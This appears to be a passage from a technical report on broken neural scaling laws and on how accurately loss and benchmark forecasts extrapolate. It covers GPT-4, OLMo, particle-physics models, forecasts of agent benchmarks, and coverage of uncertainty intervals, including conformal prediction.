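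### Shapes that a power law cannot produce

For the curve y = a + b · x^(−c), with positive b and c, the slope is −b · c · x^(−c−1), which is negative at every scale, so the curve always falls. The slope changes at the rate b · c · (c + 1) · x^(−c−2), which is always positive, so the fall always slows down. The curve therefore has no inflection point, where a fall that was speeding up starts to slow down.

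In double descent, a network's test error falls as the network grows, rises for a while, and then falls again. A power law with two breaks can reproduce this shape. With c₀ = 0.3, c₁ = −0.5 and c₂ = 0.6, the exponents of the three segments are the running sums 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, so the error falls, rises and falls. Caballero and colleagues fitted a two-break law to published results for translation models of different widths and extrapolated it past the peak. Researchers can also miss a peak. Bryant and Liu saw none in their runs, probably because they recorded the lowest loss reached during training, which flattens the peak, and because a narrow peak can fall between the model sizes tested.

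Arithmetic tasks often have an inflection point. A small model mostly guesses when trained on too few sums, improves quickly over a short range of dataset sizes, then improves more slowly. One older formula, published by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues in 2022, can represent this shape because it caps the error at the level of random guessing. It still can't represent double descent, because it gives the scale as a function of the error, so each error can occur at only one scale.

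### The 2022 benchmark

Caballero and colleagues tested the broken law on scaling curves that Alabdulmohsin's team had released. They fitted it to the smaller scales, scored it on the larger ones, and compared its scores with the team's scores for four simpler formulas. The broken law was the most accurate on 50 of 72 image tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. The next-best formula was the most accurate on 10 image tasks and 2 language tasks.

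Formulas other than the broken law did best on 22 image tasks and five language tasks. The broken law did best on 15 of the 18 curves for ImageNet, a large image collection, but on only 8 of the 18 for Caltech101, a smaller one. On one Caltech101 curve, its typical error was 0.204 in log units, compared with 0.135 for a plain power law.

The power law with a floor already did very well on language-model loss. Across five curves, its typical errors were between 0.03% and 0.17%, compared with 0.04% to 0.10% for the broken law. The broken law came first on three of the five, but the difference would hardly have mattered for planning.

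The benchmark also provides little evidence that the law can predict future breaks. In every plot in the paper, the fitted points include the region around or next to at least one break. The results show that the law can forecast well once a trend has started to turn. This is useful, but much easier than predicting the turn.

### How close the data must come

Caballero and colleagues studied the harder problem by training a tiny transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add four-digit numbers. The training sets had 144 to 1,008 examples, and each plotted result was an average of more than 1,000 runs. The error started to fall much more steeply at about 415 examples. The broken law predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the location of the break. The largest training set, with 1,008 examples,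 was only 1.4 times the size of the 720-example set.

They then removed the noise by generating points from the fitted curve. The fit still failed unless some of the points reached about 415 examples. In exact arithmetic, any stretch of a noiseless curve of this kind would determine all its constants, so the failure presumably comes from the limited precision of the curve-fitting software. A lab with noisy runs would find the fit even harder. The paper concludes that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the largest run.

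Points from before a sharp break can also be useless for forecasting what comes after it, and the paper suggests dropping them in such cases. This isn't always good advice. In some of the paper's examples, only one fitted point lies beyond the last break. One point can't determine a slope, so the accurate forecasts in those examples must have depended on the earlier points too.

Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, found a break that would have made a forecast from smaller training sets too pessimistic. They trained networks to predict how metals respond to light, using seven training sets of 2,500 to 160,000 materials. On small sets the loss fell with an exponent of 0.15 to 0.18. Somewhere between 27,000 and 52,000 materials, depending on the network, the exponent rose to between 0.38 and 0.42. A forecaster extrapolating from 20,000 materials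 with an exponent of 0.15 would have expected eight times the data to reduce the loss by 27%. The fitted break for the same network, treated as a sharp corner, gives a reduction of about 46%.

That break also depended on network size. These networks all had about 10 million parameters. When Großmann and colleagues also varied the size, networks with about a million parameters followed an ordinary power law in data, and the break appeared only in larger ones.

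### Breaks in several inputs

The 2022 law has one input, so it can't describe model size and data separately. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several inputs. On logarithmic axes, the straight segments become planes, and each break becomes a line or surface where two planes meet. With two inputs N and D, a break occurs wherever N^p · D^q reaches some constant, so the value of N at the break depends on D.

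The new formula adds terms for three other effects. A scarce input holds back performance however large the others are. Performance can't get worse than some limit, such as the loss of a model that guesses at random. And some changes, such as raising the learning rate or training repeatedly on a small dataset, hurt performance beyond a certain point.

The unified formula made the best extrapolations on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On Hoffmann and colleagues' loss data, its error was 0.0038, compared with 0.0172 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.0099 for a broken scaling law in several inputs without the added terms.

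The comparison with the plain broken law is the most informative one, because with enough breaks it and the unified formula can approximate the same surfaces. The unified formula did better because its structure rules out unlikely shapes. Without that structure, the broken law was unreliable, and its error was larger than the Chinchilla formula's on three of the eight language tasks where the paper compares them. On one of these, a set of common-sense questions for a recurrent network, its error was 0.265, compared with 0.052 for the Chinchilla formula. The unified formula had a smaller error than the Chinchilla formula on all eight tasks.

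Treating data and model size as separate inputs might allow some breaks to be found with less compute. If a break depends more on data than on model size, a small model trained on a lot of data would cross it with less compute than a large model would need, so a lab could locate the break before starting the large run. But the fitted runs would still have to come close to the break. Caballero and colleagues tested extrapolation on a task where networks show no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, and found that predicting accurately past a break required fitted points a short distance from it.

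### Do the extra constants only fit noise?

A formula with many constants can fit noise in the data and then extrapolate it. The one-break law has more constants than the example lab has runs, so the lab could fit it only by setting some of them in advance. If the lab assumed a sharp break between its second and third runs, only the last two runs would determine the final slope, and 1% noise in each would produce a 5% standard error in the forecast for u = 6. A straight line fitted to all four runs has a standard error of about 2%.

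In one test, Caballero and colleagues fitted the law to seven sizes of GPT-3 and predicted the eighth. This worked for the tasks they show, where results varied little between training runs, but they acknowledge that many other tasks would need considerably more than seven data points.

Bryant and Liu's 2026 comparison may be weaker evidence for the objection than it looks. On the Chinchilla runs that used the most compute, a two-break law had an error of 0.067, compared with 0.023 for the Chinchilla formula. But Bryant and Liu used the older law, which accepts only one input, so they combined model size, data and compute into a single number x, a step they describe as standard practice. The law must therefore predict the same loss for any two runs with the same x.

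Overfitting should produce a small error on the runs used for fitting and a large one on the held-out runs, but the broken law had large errors on both. When Bryant and Liu fitted all the Chinchilla runs, the broken law's error was 0.064 and the Chinchilla formula's was 0.018. The broken law had the same error with one break as with two, and a different formula whose only input was the quantity of data also had an error of 0.064. This suggests that the combined input carried little information beyond the quantity of data.

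A curve that takes only the amount of data as input cannot fit these runs, however many breaks it has, because it must predict the same loss for every model trained on the same amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 3.2 for a model with 70 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, and about 2.5 for one with 16 billion parameters trained on the same data. The test was therefore a fair comparison with the 2022 law as people commonly use it, but a poor test of whether breaks help. The error of 0.0099 for the plain broken law in several inputs is better evidence on that question, although it comes from the inventors of that law and probably from a different choice of held-out runs.

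The objection still has force when data are scarce, and some researchers have responded by using fewer constants. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) adds a second power law to the usual formula:

L = a + b · C^(−c) + e · C^(−f)

Caballero and colleagues show that the five-constant sum of two power laws is a special case of the one-break law, in which the size of the change in slope determines the sharpness of the break. With positive coefficients, such a sum can only become flatter as compute grows, so it cannot describe the steepening that Großmann and colleagues found.

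*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula with only four constants, L = E + A · C^(α − γ·ln C), for AI models that predict the effects of a robot's actions. On log-log axes, the slope of the excess loss, L − E, changes by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, C. The formula has no break to locate, but it assumes that the curve keeps bending at the same rate beyond the data.

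Großmann and colleagues chose between curves with a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra constant, more heavily when there are few data points. A short version of the broken law scored better than an ordinary power law. The criterion could not have been used to score the full one-break law, because with six constants and seven points the penalty involves a division by zero.

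### An interval for a break that nobody has seen

The broken law doesn't come with uncertainty estimates, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes of the one-break version it uses as a baseline. An analyst could calculate an interval in the usual way, from the uncertainty in the fitted constants. If there are plenty of runs on both sides of the break, this can work well, and it avoids the error of fitting a single straight line across it.

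If the break lies beyond the range of the runs, they barely constrain d₁, c₁ and f₁, so the interval is enormous or the software cannot compute it. Dropping the break from the model brings back the narrow interval of the power law. Restricting the constants to plausible values gives a usable interval, but the restrictions then mostly determine its width.

Suppose the example lab gives a 60% probability to no break, 20% to a break at u = 4 that halves the steepness, and 20% to a break there that doubles it. Draper's formula gives a variance between the three forecasts for u = 6 of 0.0127 in squared log units, while noise and the fitted line contribute 0.0005. The total standard deviation is 0.115, five times the straight line's 0.023. About 96% of the variance comes from probabilities that the lab did not base on its four runs.

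Better probabilities have to come from elsewhere. One source is how often similar curves have broken in the past. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* builds this frequency into a learned prior, as discussed later under averaging. Another source is knowledge of changes in how developers train AI models, such as the shift to models that reason at length before answering.

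The lab could also check for a break by doing a run at u = 5, which would cost a tenth as much as the planned run at u = 6. The result would be about three standard errors above the straight-line forecast if the steepness had halved at u = 4, and about six below it if the steepness had doubled there.

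## Forecasts checked against the large models that followed

Several teams have published comparisons between the loss they forecast for a large model and the loss it reached once trained. In some of the most accurate cases, a single curve predicted the loss to within 1% for models that used a hundred times the compute of any run in the fit. These forecasts were more accurate than the rival formulas and hidden breaks described in the last two sections might suggest.

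An accurate forecast is stronger evidence for a curve if the team fixed the curve before the large run finished, because nobody could have adjusted the formula to fit the result. In a held-out test, the result already exists and may have influenced the choice of curve, as with the rival loss formulas.

### GPT-4's loss and coding results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two forecasts that the company made before GPT-4 finished training. The first was for GPT-4's final loss on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to smaller models trained by the same methods, the largest of which used about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began and used none of the run's partial results.

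GPT-4 finished very close to the predicted curve, though it used 10,000 times as much compute as the largest run used to fit it. The example lab with four runs extrapolated by a factor of only 1,000. But OpenAI published the result as a plot, without an uncertainty interval or a figure for the error. It also withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders can't test whether a different curve would have predicted the result as well.

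The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. A pass rate can't follow a rising power law for long because it can't exceed 100%. OpenAI therefore worked with its negative logarithm, which is 2.3 for a pass rate of 10%, 0.69 for 50%, 0.11 for 90% and zero for 100%:

mean of −log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. The largest model in this fit used about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered the forecasts before training ended, using only information it had before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI plotted. The forecasts for the other groups were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. These forecasts also came without intervals.

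The miss on the easiest problems may have come from the shape of the curve. The formula has no floor, so its predicted failure rate falls toward zero as compute grows. If a model keeps making a few careless mistakes, or a few problems have faulty tests, the true curve levels off above zero, and that would show first in the easiest group. This is a guess, since OpenAI doesn't offer an explanation.

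The forecast also didn't cover coding ability as a whole. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate on selected problems, not the headline HumanEval score of 67.0%. OpenAI says some capabilities remain hard to predict, such as performance on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet sensibly when it already knows how the bet turned out. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A curve fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

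### Five particle-physics models

The advance forecast with the most complete published numbers comes from particle physics rather than language modeling. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) studied networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in an accelerator. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 small runs, the largest of which used 3 × 10^18 operations, and then trained five larger models.

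| Parameters | Compute relative to largest fitted run | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 times | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 times | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 times | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 times | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 times | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The average error was 0.26%. The law held even though the large runs used 32 times as many jets per update as the small runs and made 2.8 passes over the data, while the small runs made less than one.

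The factor of 113 in compute exaggerates the length of the extrapolation, though. The small runs used up to 1 billion jets and the five large ones used 3 billion, so data increased only threefold. Model size may not have increased at all, since the small runs seem to have drawn from the same set of sizes as the large ones. The large runs were new in combining a large model with a lot of data. In the fitted formula, the data term accounts for about 97% of the predicted loss for the largest model.

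Uslu and colleagues gave intervals for the exponents but none for the predicted losses. The 10th to 90th percentile range was 0.14 to 0.29 for model size and 0.057 to 0.063 for data. They couldn't determine the floor, because values up to about 0.2 fitted the runs almost as well as their best fit of zero.

A rough calculation shows that this doubt mattered little here. A second curve with a floor of 0.2, and the same height and slope as the fitted one in the middle of the data, predicts a loss about 0.7% higher at 3 billion jets. The five results would therefore have looked respectable with either floor, so they are weak evidence for choosing between them. At 300 billion jets the two curves would be about 4% apart. The forecasts for the four largest models drift steadily from too high to too low, as they would if the true curve were flattening slightly, but four runs are too few to be sure.

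### From loss to benchmark scores

Developers and policymakers usually care more about what an AI model can do than about its loss. Most forecasts of benchmark scores now take two steps. The forecaster uses a scaling law to predict the model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, then uses an S-curve to convert that loss into accuracy. The curve starts near the accuracy of random guessing, rises, and levels off near 100%.

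*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) used this method to forecast how Meta's model with 405 billion parameters would score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The small runs used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations. The forecast extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of compute and came out slightly below the large model's actual score. It covered only one benchmark and had no interval. Meta made no dated commitment like OpenAI's, so the forecast counts as a held-out test. The second step also extrapolated less far than the first, because Meta fitted the S-curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs.

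A more informative test used the same method on eight benchmarks. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a "ladder" of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used it to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets. By the usual estimate, the targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder.

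Bhagia and colleagues fitted Chinchilla's loss formula separately to each benchmark. The table gives the errors in percentage points of accuracy. For the last column, they used the loss on general web text instead of the loss on the benchmark's correct answers.

| Benchmark | Questions | 7B model | 13B model | 7B model, from web-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
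| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 |

On four of the eight benchmarks, the forecasts for both models were within about 2 points of the results, which would be accurate enough for most planning. The forecasts were worst on ARC Challenge, where Llama 3's forecast had gone well. For the 7B model, the forecast was about 51% and the result was about 61%. Chance in the choice of the benchmark's 1,172 questions would typically move a score by only 1.4 points, so it explains little of that gap.

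Both steps contributed to the error. When Bhagia and colleagues put the true loss into the S-curve, the accuracy forecast was still nearly 5 points too low. The loss forecast was also 7% too high, which lowered the accuracy forecast by nearly 6 more points. On CommonsenseQA the loss forecast was off by 11.7%, but the S-curve is much gentler, so the accuracy forecast missed by only 3 points. On HellaSwag the curve is so steep that an error of 0.01 in the loss can shift the accuracy forecast by 2 points.

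Switching to web-text loss nearly eliminated the ARC errors but made those on HellaSwag and Social IQa worse. Switching instead to a loss that also takes account of the wrong answers gave an error of 9 points on MMLU for the 7B model. All of these forecasts used the same ladder, so the spread between them is structural uncertainty. Bhagia and colleagues recommend the loss on correct answers because it did best on the two benchmarks with the most questions. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, web-text loss gave smaller errors for both models, with 2.0 points against 3.8 for the 7B model and 3.5 against 4.2 for the 13B. A forecaster without the target models' results would have had trouble choosing which loss to use.

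The paper's plots show prediction intervals around the S-curve, but these intervals start from the large model's true loss, so they leave out the error in forecasting that loss.

Bhagia and colleagues suggest identifying benchmarks that are likely to be forecast poorly by checking how much a benchmark's loss varies over the last ten saved versions of a small model. Across ten benchmarks (the eight above and two they had set aside as too noisy), they found a correlation of 0.82 between this noise and the error of the S-curve step. That figure depends heavily on Winogrande, one of the two noisy benchmarks. Without it, the published numbers give a correlation of about 0.33. The correlation with the error of the whole two-step forecast, which is the error users would care about, is also only about 0.3. ARC Challenge had less noise than average.

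The ladder failed completely on another format of the same questions. In the tests above, the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each answer and takes the most probable one. In the more familiar format, the model is shown all the options and picks a letter, and small models just guess. During the training of the two large models, accuracy stayed at chance, then shot up at about the same point on every benchmark, then rose slowly, a pattern no S-curve could describe. To forecast the MMLU score in this format, Bhagia and colleagues needed data from the target runs themselves, up to about half of the 7B run and a quarter of the 13B run. The forecasts then came within 0.4 points, which fits the earlier finding that the curve works once the data extend past the break.

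### Tasks without a simple trend

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. If a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 30% to 40% and that of the top wrong option from 25% to 45%, its loss on the correct answer improves, but it now gets the question wrong.

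Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data to see how often task performance, after a suitable transformation, varies linearly with pretraining loss. They found a close fit in 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely.

Some of the other 61% of tasks may still be predictable, because Lourie and colleagues tested only one simple family of curves, and an S-curve or a curve with a break might fit where those don't. But a forecaster who has seen only small models doesn't know whether a simple curve will fit a new task, and the usual error bar is calculated as if it will. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues point to a more hopeful result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same pretraining loss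 have the same level of capability if they were trained on the same data, even if their architectures differ.

Averages over many tasks are much easier to forecast. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts of both loss and task performance on held-out models. They fitted a four-constant version of the Chinchilla formula to five small runs. It predicted the loss of two models, the larger with 6.9 billion parameters, to within 0.7%. The five runs together used about 300 times less compute than whichever of the two models took more to train.

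To forecast task performance, they assumed that the average error rate over 17 benchmarks falls exponentially towards a limit as the loss falls. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained separately on each of three collections of text, the forecasts of that average were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of its value. The forecasts of the error rate on HellaSwag alone were off by 26%, 80% and 82%. Presumably, forecasts that are too high for some tasks and too low for others cancel out in the average.

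Some of that accuracy must have been luck, because the forecast depended so heavily on one model. The fit for task performance used six models, and when Gadre and colleagues dropped the largest, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

### Two recipes whose curves crossed early

Labs also use scaling laws to choose between training recipes. In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, Xiao (2024) tried this with two recipes for a language model. One was a carefully tuned baseline. The other made several changes, including to how the training algorithm rescaled its updates. The changed recipe gave a lower loss in small runs. Xiao fitted a power law with a floor to five runs of each recipe, using up to 40 exaflops of compute (an exaflop here is 10^18 operations in total), and then trained larger models.

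The fitted curves crossed between 4,000 and 5,000 exaflops, above which the baseline should have performed better. The actual crossing came between 200 and 300 exaflops, at 13 to 25 times less compute. The new recipe departed from its curve at about 300 exaflops and the baseline from its own at about 1,000, so both curves failed at less than 30 times the largest compute used to fit them. The test used held-out results but gave no uncertainty intervals, and Xiao calls the fit naive.

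Forecasting where two curves cross is much harder than forecasting either one, so a method that is excellent for planning one large run can be far too inaccurate for choosing which recipe to use in it. Suppose the new recipe's loss is 1% lower than the old one's at 40 exaflops, and the fitted curves show that gap shrinking by 0.5 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. The fitted curves then cross at 4,000 exaflops. If the gap really shrinks by 1.25 points per tenfold increase, the crossing comes at about 250 exaflops. The forecast of the gap at 250 exaflops is wrong by only 0.6% of the loss, slightly less than the largest error in the particle-physics test.

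Xiao never found the cause of this crossing but explained two others. In one, a fixed learning rate and a rate that shrinks as the network gets wider gave almost the same loss up to a certain width. Beyond that width, the fixed rate did increasingly worse than the shrinking one, so the small runs hadn't revealed the problem.

That may be the main difference between Xiao's experiment and GPT-4. OpenAI describes a large part of the GPT-4 project as building training methods that behave predictably at every scale, because tuning the final run wasn't feasible. Uslu and colleagues tried several learning rates for each small run and kept the best result. A smooth curve depends on keeping settings close to optimal as models grow, which takes work. Xiao notes that the conditions behind OpenAI's success remain unclear.

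### A forecast for January 2026

The forecasts so far had scale on the horizontal axis, but Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used dates, as do the time-horizon forecasts discussed later. In February 2025 they predicted the best scores that AI agents would reach by January 2026 on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from GitHub. Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's result gets 1.

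They first fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of leading models by release date, then fitted an S-curve that maps Elo rating to benchmark score. The Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

They chose the method after backtesting six methods on 38 models and six older benchmarks, fitting each method to earlier models and scoring it on later ones. The chosen method, which goes from date to Elo to score, had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, against 12.5 for an S-curve fitted directly to dates. One alternative did better, at 8.2 points, but it needed benchmark results that many leading models lacked. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest was weak evidence of how accurate a forecast eleven months ahead would be.

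An agent's performance also depends on elicitation, the effort people put into the prompts and tools around the AI model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up and 62% with the best public set-up known to use it. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation, except on RE-Bench, where they had data only for weak elicitation.

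The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which also gives the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people on the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for end of 2025 | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 (weak elicitation) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

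The forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 16 points too low on Cybench and 0.40 too low on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues also gave dates for higher scores, which can be used to convert these errors roughly into months. SWE-bench Verified scores ended the year about three months behind the forecast, Cybench scores about six months ahead, and RE-Bench scores well over a year ahead.

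The paper gives bootstrap ranges, each from 10,000 resamples, for the date when agents would pass a threshold, but it gives no intervals for the January scores.

| Threshold | Central date | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, strong elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| 90% on Cybench, strong elicitation | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

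By the end of 2025, models had passed only the RE-Bench threshold, about a year before its central forecast date. If no model had passed it before August, the result was within the forecast range, but in the first five months of a range nearly eight years long. The other two scores were still below 90%, which was consistent with their ranges but not enough to confirm them.

Doubling the typical error in the backtest would have given a crude interval of about 19 points either side of each forecast score. The results for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench fell within that interval. For RE-Bench, scaling the interval to the S-curve's ceiling of 1.67 gives a range of roughly 0.4 to 1.05, and the result was above it.

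Pimpale and colleagues warned that a new kind of model might make their forecasts too low. OpenAI had recently released o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, and the forecast did not account for the extra compute spent at that stage. Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), adds that some of the team believed the forecasts were too low.

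The warning was right about the direction of the error on Cybench and RE-Bench, but what it warned about doesn't explain the whole error. The RE-Bench forecast assumed weak elicitation, so it is unfair to compare it with the best reported score. That score, from Gemini 3 Pro, also covers only five of the seven problems. On Cybench, as Pimpale and colleagues noted at the time, people had put little effort into elicitation, and more effort would have raised scores even without reasoning models.

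On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was already too high, so raising it in response to the warning would have increased the error. The survey's forecasters and AI 2027 overshot by about as much. AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The S-curve assumed that agents could eventually solve every problem. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty, and the models it has run have together solved 87% of the benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues were in effect predicting that one agent would match that combined result by January. Assuming a lower ceiling might have improved the forecast, but Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems explain a best score near 80% and finds the shortfall puzzling.

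### Why these cases give no coverage figure

We can't tell from these cases how often such forecasts land inside their 95% intervals, mainly because there are almost no intervals to check. OpenAI, Meta and Xiao gave single curves. Uslu and colleagues gave ranges for exponents, Bhagia and colleagues for one of two steps, and Pimpale and colleagues for dates. An error of 0.26% is small, but without an interval nobody can say whether the forecaster should have expected 0.1% or 2%.

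Even if every forecast had an interval, there would be too few independent results to check the intervals' coverage. The five particle-physics models all test one fit, and the eight OLMo benchmarks share one ladder, so the errors within each group could easily have a common cause. If the results of five independent forecasts all fell inside their intervals, the real coverage could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Showing that coverage is above 90% would take 29 hits in a row. Researchers can check more forecasts by simulating them from existing small runs, as the next section explains, but those extrapolations are much shorter than OpenAI's.

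Published forecasts are probably also more accurate than forecasts overall, because labs have more reason to publish their successes. When a large run misses its forecast, the lab may conclude that something is wrong with the training code, fix it, and never mention the forecast. As an invented example, suppose half of all forecasts succeed, and labs publish 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Then about 82% of published forecasts will be successes. I know of no measurement of the real rates.

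Selection can also favor failures. Xiao, and Lourie and colleagues in 2025, reported curves that failed as their main finding, and their papers would have been less interesting if every curve had held. A count of the successes and failures in this section would therefore reflect what people choose to publish more than how often a single curve is right. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts for a range of capabilities before each large training run began, and that it hoped others would do the same. A public register of such forecasts, with intervals, would fix most of these problems.

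## How often loss intervals contain the held-out result

There are few published intervals to check, so the direct measurements of coverage come from simulations, in which researchers generate the data and therefore know the true answer.

### Coverage when the formula is right

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) built a formula for benchmark scores rather than loss. It gives each family of AI models a few hidden skills, such as mathematics, which grow with model size and training data. Each benchmark draws on those skills in different proportions. To test their 95% confidence intervals, they used the formula to generate scores for 100 to 200 simulated families, fitted it to those scores, and counted how often each interval contained the true value of the constant it estimated. They repeated this 200 times for each set-up.

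The intervals for the effects of size and data had coverage between 91% and 100%, so the usual method can achieve about the intended coverage when the formula is right. Coverage was lower for some of the other constants, falling as low as 72% for the weights that link skills to benchmarks. For one benchmark's baseline difficulty, it was 90% with 100 families, 73% with 150 and 53% with 200. Cai and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the computation is the cause. A small bias in the estimates would make coverage fall as families are added, because the intervals narrow but the bias doesn't shrink.

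These intervals are for constants, not future results. Cai and colleagues also calculated 95% prediction intervals for the scores of held-out models such as Qwen 2 72B. They report that nearly all the intervals contained the actual score, but don't give a count. The fit still included models of about the same size from other families, so the test involved little extrapolation.

### 61% on simulated Pythia data

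In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested intervals for loss at scales beyond the data. They simulated results resembling those of Pythia, a public family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law by ordinary least squares. The usual 95% intervals had a joint coverage of 61.3%. Their own method aimed for 90% and reached 89.7%.

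Joint coverage normally means the share of simulated data sets in which every interval contains its result. Under this definition, 61% might not be a failure. If a forecaster gives intervals for ten scales and each independently has a 95% chance of containing its result, all ten do so only 60% of the time, though forecasts from a single fit tend to miss together, which raises the joint figure. The phrase could also mean coverage pooled over all the held-out scales. The 89.7% makes the pooled reading more likely, since a method that covers single results 90% of the time would usually have joint coverage below 90% under the first definition.

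Bukkapatnam and Karuturi attribute the shortfall to the usual interval's assumptions that the noise is normal and the formula is correct. The 61% figure doesn't show how much each assumption contributes. They also call the usual intervals confidence intervals, which may mean the intervals left out the noise of a new run. If so, part of the shortfall had nothing to do with extrapolation. Even in the middle of the range covered by eight runs, a correct 95% confidence interval for the curve contains a new result only about 49% of the time.

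The bigger limitation is that whoever designs a simulation also chooses how the true curve bends. Take the lab from earlier, which fitted a straight line to four runs when the true curve had a floor. Suppose it repeated the whole exercise many times, with 1% noise in every run. Its 95% prediction intervals would have these coverages:

| Decades beyond the largest run | True curve is a straight line | True curve has a floor |
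|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 59% |
| 2 | 95% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | Under 1% |

A simulation can therefore produce almost any coverage. The 61% coverage shows that the usual interval can fail badly in a plausible-looking case, but measuring how often real curves bend requires data from actual training runs.

### Widening a forecast by past errors

The method that reached 89.7% is split conformal prediction. It doesn't derive the interval from a theory of the noise. It measures how wrong the curve has been on runs it hadn't seen, and assumes that the next error will be similar. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) sets out the general recipe, which for a scaling law goes as follows:

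1. Fit the curve to the smaller runs.
2. Predict the larger runs kept aside for calibration, and record the size of each error. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use errors in the logarithm of the loss, so the interval is a percentage of the forecast.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated miss rate.
4. Extend the new forecast by that amount in each direction.

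Suppose the example lab trains nine more runs, all at u = 4, one decade past its original four. The straight line predicts a loss of 2.51 there, and the nine results miss it by 1.3%, 1.8%, 2.2%, 2.5%, 2.7%, 3.0%, 3.3%, 3.6% and 4.2% in log terms. With the errors ranked from smallest to largest, a 90% interval uses the one at position 10 × 0.9 = 9, which is 4.2%. The lab's interval for a tenth run at that scale is therefore 2.41 to 2.62, which contains the true curve's value of 2.58. An 80% interval would use the eighth error, 3.6%.

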